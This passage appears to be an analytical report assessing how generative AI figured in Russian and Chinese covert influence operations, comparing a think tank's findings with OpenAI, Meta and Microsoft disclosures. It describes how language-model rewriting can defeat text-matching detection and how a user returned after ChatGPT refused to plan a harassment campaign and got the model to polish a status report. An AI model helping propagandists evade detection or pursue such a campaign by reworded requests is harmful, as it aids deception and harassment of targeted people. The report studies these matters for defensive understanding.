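The FBI later obtained better evidence. OpenAI's records showed that people connected with Doppelganger had bought accounts to write and edit articles and comments for RRN and related sites. Through browser cookies, Google's records linked an email address behind one of these accounts to 37 other mailboxes, one named after Election Watch's web address. Such a link means that both mailboxes had been opened on the same device. This evidence makes Recorded Future's judgment considerably more probable, though it does not prove that AI wrote any particular article.

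The agent gave less evidence for AI-made pictures. Drawing on Meta's records, the agent described an "apparent use" of AI to make images and videos for advertisements attacking American politicians. Pages with names like CNN California placed some of these advertisements. The agent did not explain how the FBI had recognised the images and videos as AI-made.

### What ASD said about Doppelganger

ASD mostly relayed the government's findings. It commented on AI in the campaign mainly in the German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger*, which ASD published in the week of the seizures. The article said that Doppelganger relied on "cutting-edge AI" to produce material such as paid advertisements. That phrase came from Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*.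 In the same press release, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco spoke of "AI-generated false narratives on social media", but the department's own account of the operators' methods mentions AI tools only for some of the advertisements. ASD left out the OpenAI accounts, which were the best evidence of AI use in the affidavit.

The article also said that six employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had been sanctioned for their role in Doppelganger. According to DFRLab, the US Treasury announced sanctions on RT staff and ANO Dialog together, but accused only ANO Dialog of taking part in Doppelganger. ASD seems to have conflated the two cases.

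ASD's shorter items contained less about AI. Its co-managing director, Rachael Dean Wilson, commented on the seizures in that week's newsletter but did not mention AI. The entry in ASD's incident database, *US authorities seize web domains linked to Russian election interference effort*, did not mention it either.

Later in September, Peter Benzoni commented in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's newsletter on two fake British news sites that had used AI to publish false stories about Western companies in Ukraine. He called their tactics "consistent with" those in the Justice Department's case. The description is fair, but shared tactics are weak evidence of a shared operator, since anyone can copy a newspaper's website.

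After the election, ASD discussed the 32 domains again in the German Marshall Fund's *Interference Interrupted* (2024). The paper, which does not mention AI, argues that the vote ran smoothly partly because the government exposed foreign operations early, used indictments, sanctions and seizures against them, and worked more closely with state officials.

Some of that credit is probably deserved, particularly for the quick debunking of fake videos in the last days of voting. The case for crediting the seizures is weaker. About a month after them, DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) documented twelve new sites connected to the seized domains. This shows that the campaign survived into October 2024, but not whether Doppelganger is still running in 2026. A small audience after the seizures would not show that they had worked, because the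 Ukrainian campaign that Recorded Future described had already failed to attract readers ten months before the seizures.

### The Information Laundromat

ASD's own network research focused on copied RT articles. Its partner, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), had studied Doppelganger since 2022, according to ISD's *Recent DOJ Action Targets Russian Information Operation at Centre of ISD Research* (2024). The EU banned RT in March 2022, but RT's articles continued to appear on other websites, often with no indication of their source, a practice known as content laundering. To find the copies, ASD, ISD and the University of Amsterdam built the Information Laundromat, which compares websites by their text and by technical traces such as shared analytics codes.

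Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, applied the text comparison to 1,547 RT articles from 2023, made up of 490 opinion pieces and 1,057 articles with "Zelensky" or "NATO" in the headline. Opinion pieces are useful because they have distinctive wording and a named author. The tool ran each article through four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism detector, once as if from the United States and once as if from Belgium, and kept up to 40 results from each search engine.

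It then scored each result by gestalt string matching. In its usual form, this method finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then the longest shared runs on either side of it, and so on. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in all these runs and T is the total length of both texts. Two identical articles of 1,000 characters score 2,000/2,000, or 100%. If one of them sits on a page with another 1,000 characters of menus and sidebars, the score falls to 2,000/3,000, or 67%, so the researchers could not require near-perfect matches.

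Instead they averaged the scores for each domain and asked for more matches where the average was lower:

| Domain's average score | Matching pages required |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 1 |
| 70% to just under 80% | 2 |
| 60% to just under 70% | 3 |
| Below 60% | Excluded |

This cut 3,600 domains to 391. The researchers then removed five by hand, all of which had matched a short item about Finland joining NATO, leaving 386, or "roughly 400". They thought closer checking might remove about 20 more, but that the method had probably missed more sites than it had wrongly included. The cut-off was not entirely clean, because the published list includes Facebook at 59.4% and Telegram at 56.7%.

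The EU ban blocked RT's own site from the Belgian results, but 321 of the 386 domains still appeared there. They included news aggregators, a Hezbollah television channel, a yoga movement whose founder French police had arrested, and a men's interest site that ran RT's world news next to articles on grilling. The "San Francisco Telegraph" put its own name on RT's articles. Reddit, which bans links to RT, was the fourth most frequent domain, partly because users linked to swentr.site, a replica of RT's website. RT's parent company, TV-Novosti, had registered that domain three days after the ban.

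A site's registration by RT's parent company is good evidence that RT was involved, but the researchers had no such evidence for most of the sites. Schafer and colleagues stressed that they could not determine intent and assumed that most of the sites were not coordinated. Some sites openly credited RT, much as newspapers credit a news agency. The study also didn't measure the sites' audiences.

ASD was less careful about Doppelganger. *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* said that ASD and its partners had "similarly discovered a network of roughly 400 domains", which suggests a single organised operation. As with Hamilton 68, the publicity left out a caveat from the research, but this time ASD itself was responsible. The comparison with Doppelganger is also loose because SDA commissioned original articles for its fake newspapers, and a search for copies of RT articles would not normally find them.

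### The autumn 2024 follow-up

In September 2024, the Alliance for Securing Democracy began running new articles from RT and its Spanish-language service through the tool every day. A domain could appear on the dashboard after a single match if that match scored above 90%, or with any average score if it had ten or more matches. Every match had to score above 60%.

Just before the election, the Alliance for Securing Democracy published *RT's End Around*, with results for 1 September to 30 October. Its rankings used a stricter average of 80%. Only three of the top 20 English-language domains were new since the May report, so months of publicity had not stopped most of the main copiers. The Big News Network, a company with more than 500 sites that pose as local or national outlets, came first, with nearly 600 RT articles on its main site alone. Most of its copies named RT as the source.

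One of the new domains, rurtnews.com, was another replica of RT's site. It dated from April 2024 and shared a Google Analytics code and a host name with RT.com and swentr.site. ASD concluded that the Russian government or its state media "almost certainly" controlled it, but "very likely" would have been safer. The analytics code is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who copies an entire web page can copy the code too. The shared host name and the resemblance to swentr.site support ASD's conclusion, but ASD had no registration record like the one that tied swentr.site to TV-Novosti.

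The third most frequent Spanish-language domain was El Universal, a Venezuelan newspaper aligned with Nicolás Maduro's government. It had over five million followers on X, a far larger potential audience than any of the English-language copiers had, though follower counts do not measure how many people read the RT articles.

### What happens when AI rewrites the article

String matching works because copiers change little of the text. In January 2023, ASD had found a network of more than 150 fake American local news sites, some of which copied RT with small changes. One site, littlerockarnews.com, changed "real scandal" to "actual scandal" in an RT headline about Edward Snowden, and "classified materials" to "delicate supplies" in the text. The supposed author, Judy Allen, published dozens of articles a day. Schafer and colleagues thought her photograph was probably AI-generated, mainly because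 a reverse image search found no other copy, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

An early version of the tool still found the article after a few words were swapped, because long stretches of text stayed intact. But a modern language model can rewrite every sentence and keep the argument, leaving only names and stock phrases in common. The score may then fall below 60%. The tool may not score the rewritten article at all, since it can compare only what the search engines return. Software that compares meaning could catch some of these rewrites, but it would also flag legitimate articles about the same speech or battle.

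The researchers acknowledged that their method was less likely to detect articles that people or software had translated or heavily altered, and wrote that the Little Rock site "foreshadows future detection challenges" now that generative AI is widely available. Investigators can also trace a site through its analytics code or server, which stay the same when an article is rewritten, but a careful operator can change those too.

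## Comparing the findings with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft disclosures

ASD's text-matching tool could lose track of an article once a language model had rewritten it. The company running the model may still have the original text, the rewritten version and details of the account that requested it. In 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began publishing what it learns about influence operations from such records. Meta and Microsoft had already been reporting on influence operations, using different data.

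### What each party can see

OpenAI can read a user's prompts and the model's answers, but it cannot see where a text goes once the user copies it out of ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. Its investigators therefore search the web for posts that match the output and study the accounts that posted them. This method works only for OpenAI's own models, because the company cannot read the prompts or output of a model that an operator has downloaded and runs on a local computer.

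Meta can see which accounts work together on Facebook and Instagram, who pays for their advertisements and who follows them, but not the prompts an operator typed into another company's model. It therefore has to judge from the finished text or picture whether AI made it. Microsoft's analysts follow state-linked hackers and propagandists across the company's own services and the wider web. ASD had to work from public posts, websites, court papers and whatever the companies chose to publish.

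Agreement among the companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on one another. OpenAI and Meta had separate data on Spamouflage, but OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) cites attributions by Meta and the FBI. Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote Meta's 2023 report on the network, had become principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team by May 2024, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China*.

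### OpenAI's account of May 2024

OpenAI announced on 30 May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert operations, including Spamouflage and Doppelganger.

Spamouflage's operators used ChatGPT partly for routine tasks. They debugged code for revealscum.com, a website that published personal information about Chinese dissidents and called them traitors, though OpenAI's models did not write the site's text. They asked for summaries of posts by Beijing's critics, and one operator asked about camera lenses. They also generated posts and articles, mainly in Chinese but also in English, Japanese and Korean. Some of these accused Japan of polluting the Pacific with waste water from Fukushima.

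AI text seems to have made up only a minority of the network's output. Many of the accounts posted more material in clumsy English. OpenAI reasonably took this as a sign that people had written it, although an old translation program could produce clumsy English too.

OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes four clusters of users within the operation. One wrote comments in five languages for X and the humour site 9GAG. Another translated Russian articles into English and French, many of them for Reliable Recent News. A third wrote and corrected articles for a French site, and the last turned articles from a German site into Facebook posts. OpenAI also reported that the operation produced headlines. The FBI affidavit that followed in September described similar work.

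OpenAI rated the reach of the five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and none scored above Category Two. Category One means activity on one platform that spreads no further. Category Two means posting on several platforms without spreading to real communities. Category Three covers spread to several communities on several platforms, and Category Four begins when mainstream media pick up the material.

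The Doppelganger figures show how OpenAI reached that rating. A typical post on 9GAG got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. A typical post on X had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests that bots shared it. This is good evidence of a small audience, but only for the posts OpenAI had found.

### What Meta and Microsoft found

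That August, Meta similarly judged that generative AI gave covert operations "only incremental" gains in productivity and content, according to Euronews' *An EU Commission probe into Facebook and Instagram's handling of Russian fake* (2024). The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that Meta had also seen Doppelganger use AI to write posts and translate.

After the US election, Clegg (2024) repeated this judgment for Meta in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*. AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The figure is reassuring about deepfakes, at least those that fact-checkers noticed, but it is weak evidence about AI-written comments, which fact-checkers would seldom recognise and have little reason to rate.

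Clegg also wrote that Meta had stopped the vast majority of Doppelganger's attempts to reach Americans in October and November 2024 before any user saw them. But many of the campaign's brands were still active on X and Telegram.

Microsoft wrote in August 2024 that nearly all the foreign actors it tracked had tried AI content, but that many had gone back to simpler methods, such as crude edits and false stories under a trusted logo. In October 2025 it reported more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. This count doesn't measure whether more people saw or believed the content.

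Generative AI had become routine by 2026. Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used it in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. Doppelganger had broken up into smaller campaigns. Its mass advertising stopped in late January, resumed in March aimed at Hungary's election, and went back to France and Germany in May. ANO Dialog, one of its original contractors, ran a separate network aimed at the Armenian election. The network's personas included "Ani, 25", a probably AI-generated woman supposedly living between Berlin and Yerevan. The personas looked the same in videos as in their AI-made profile photos, and matching the two would once have taken much more work.

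Meta maintained that its defences still worked because they look for suspicious behaviour and technical traces, whatever the content. As evidence, it pointed out that it had found all these networks this way. But the report would not include networks that evaded the method, so its failure rate cannot be estimated from these cases.

| Source | On Spamouflage | On Doppelganger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts for code, research and multilingual posts | Prompts for comments, translations and headlines |
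| Meta | How the clusters fit together; link to Chinese law enforcement | Names of contractors; blocked advertisements; the later split |
| Microsoft | AI-made content about Taiwan's election | Tracking of the operators under the name Storm-1099 |
| ASD | Relayed Microsoft's findings about attacks on a congressman | Relayed the US government's case |

### How ASD used the disclosures

ASD's best-known forecast about AI came before most of these findings. In the German Marshall Fund's *What to Watch*, published ahead of the 2024 presidential primaries, Rachael Dean Wilson predicted that generative AI would "supercharge bad actors' ability" to launch sophisticated cyberattacks and flood platforms with realistic falsehoods. In the same article, Bret Schafer thought AI content would almost certainly play a part in manipulation campaigns but was not certain that it would "fundamentally change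 the threat environment", and worried more about platforms that had cut their safety teams.

Schafer's doubt fits what OpenAI and Meta later reported, though it was a prediction made without their evidence. Schafer's public emphasis may also have varied. A short notice from the Alliance for Securing Democracy advertised a radio interview with Schafer about how authoritarian governments had used AI to "supercharge" the spread of false or polarising information, although the wording may have been the publicist's.

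In late October 2024, ASD's weekly newsletter, the Securing Democracy Dispatch, reported a finding by US intelligence officials that Russian actors had created and spread false claims of sexual abuse against the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. The material, which included a manipulated video, drew millions of views. Wilson warned readers about fake "straight to camera videos" but did not say that this one was made with AI. The issue also quoted Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, who said that little AI-generated content had appeared so far but still considered its speed and reach the real threat. The newsletter did not cite OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft.

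ASD's experts did not cite them either in the comments it published just before the vote. The introduction named the "weaponization" of AI among the growing threats. David Salvo worried about deepfakes that appeared to show cheating at polling places. Schafer was most concerned about the days after a close result, when people could present any honest mistake as fraud.

ASD relayed company findings elsewhere. Welch used Meta's takedown to argue that Chinese operations were growing, and Sikora and Schafer credited Microsoft for their entry on Alabama. ASD did not test either finding with evidence of its own. It could not have checked OpenAI's prompts, but it could have looked up the posts and websites the company identified. Schafer was sceptical of the threat from AI, but ASD did not dispute a company's attribution or rating in any of these pieces.

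### OpenAI's reports of 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers corrected OpenAI in at least one case. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited flaws in the sites to add material without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two.

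The same report described a Chinese operation that attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists. Its accounts resembled Spamouflage's, but OpenAI found no technical link and treated the two as separate operations. Its operators used ChatGPT to look for niche forums and lists of Tibetan names, much as they might have used a search engine. OpenAI concluded that this gave them "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability".

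OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more revealing case. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it.

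The status report mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes that matched the plan. Few people would invent that phrase independently, so the match is good evidence that the campaign was real. The user also described a website whose name appeared in revealscum.com's logo, which connects the user's reports to Spamouflage. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the planners. The user's reports mentioned Chinese models that local teams could run themselves, such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

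In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, often with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought that group's operators probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and was connected to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI put the second campaign in Category One and found no evidence that either campaign had spread far beyond its own accounts.

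The Russian campaign of August 2026 was more elaborate. It centred on the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users in Russia generated posts promoting the institute and told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI's models did not generate the website's articles.

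Each company saw a different part of this campaign. Meta counted about 200 followers for the network's Facebook Pages and about 200 for its Instagram accounts. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three, noting that the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Based on Meta's figures alone, the campaign would have seemed to have almost no audience.

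In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt adds that Meta acted after reviewing information from OpenAI. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. The commentary's introduction credits ChatGPT with building the institute, which goes further than OpenAI's account of promotional posts.

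### What the companies stand to gain

These reports also serve the companies that publish them. OpenAI advertises its models' safety when it describes them refusing a Chinese official, and Meta defends its own record when it reports that it blocked Doppelganger before anyone saw it. Both companies benefit if the public believes that AI misuse is a real problem that requires their investigators, but is too ineffective to require stricter laws.

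The conflict of interest is strongest in the June 2026 report, where OpenAI described a covert campaign against data centres, which it depends on, while promoting what it calls "democratic AI". OpenAI acknowledged that Americans already had genuine concerns about energy prices. Still, a reader could easily conclude that complaints about data centres are Chinese propaganda, although an argument about electricity bills can be sound even when a fake American account repeats it.

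There are still reasons to trust much of the evidence. OpenAI gains little from admitting that propagandists use its product, and some of its findings are awkward for it. For example, it gave a pro-Russian operation aimed at Africa, which it named No Bell, a Category Four rating because news sites there had published some of the operation's articles. OpenAI also publishes domain names, hashtags and screenshots that outsiders can check, although they cannot check which accounts it missed or chose to leave out.

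### Does AI make operations more effective?

AI could help an influence operation produce more content, reach more people or persuade them better. The evidence is strongest for production. OpenAI found that all five operations in its May 2024 report used its models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for a European research centre on hybrid threats, also concludes that AI tools make propaganda cheaper and easier to produce at scale and to personalise. It draws on existing research and an expert workshop, so it adds no new measurement of the effect.

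In a 2025 PNAS Nexus paper, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined how AI affected a real propaganda site. DCWeekly, a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet, began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' stories in September 2023. The researchers compared articles from before and after the change and found that the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects afterward. In a survey experiment with American readers, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

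This helps a propagandist, because the site could publish more without making each article less convincing. But the study followed a single site, which may have changed its staff or budget at about the same time. The survey also gave participants the articles, so it did not test whether the site could attract readers.

Finding readers has been the harder part. Nimmo told Michigan Public that the operations had new technology but still struggled to fool people. Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, is the best example. A user linked to it asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six accounts on X each posted one. The most successful tweet, which got over 150,000 views, came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful, which got 57, came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the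 use of AI. That seems right, although the comparison includes no human-written tweets and so cannot show whether AI helped or hurt.

Chinese operators have also struggled to attract engagement. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi recorded one unit's own count of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. None of the Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views.

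Wilson's forecast therefore looks half right. AI did make it easier to produce false material in 2024, but the companies did not find the flood that Wilson expected, and the Russian material that drew millions of views that October may have been made without AI. The forecast may have been more early than wrong. In Taiwan in 2026, journalists traced tens of millions of views to a network of AI-faked videos, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI-made material will get little engagement.

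Low engagement may also be a poor guide to harm. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, an OpenAI newsletter that accompanied the February 2026 report, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, argued that counting likes and retweets misses the point of China's operations. Baker thought the size of the organisation mattered more. The user's reports described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. But the number of operators measures effort, and a large operation can still reach very few people.

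The argument is stronger when the target is one person, because a harassment campaign can succeed without any public audience if the victim gives up or a platform suspends the account. According to the same user, operators spread a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, posed as US immigration officials to frighten another critic, and filed thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo's account on X. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account, but not that the complaints were the cause. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The user said that some of the false complaints used AI-generated screenshots as evidence, but most of the other tactics needed only fake accounts and persistence.
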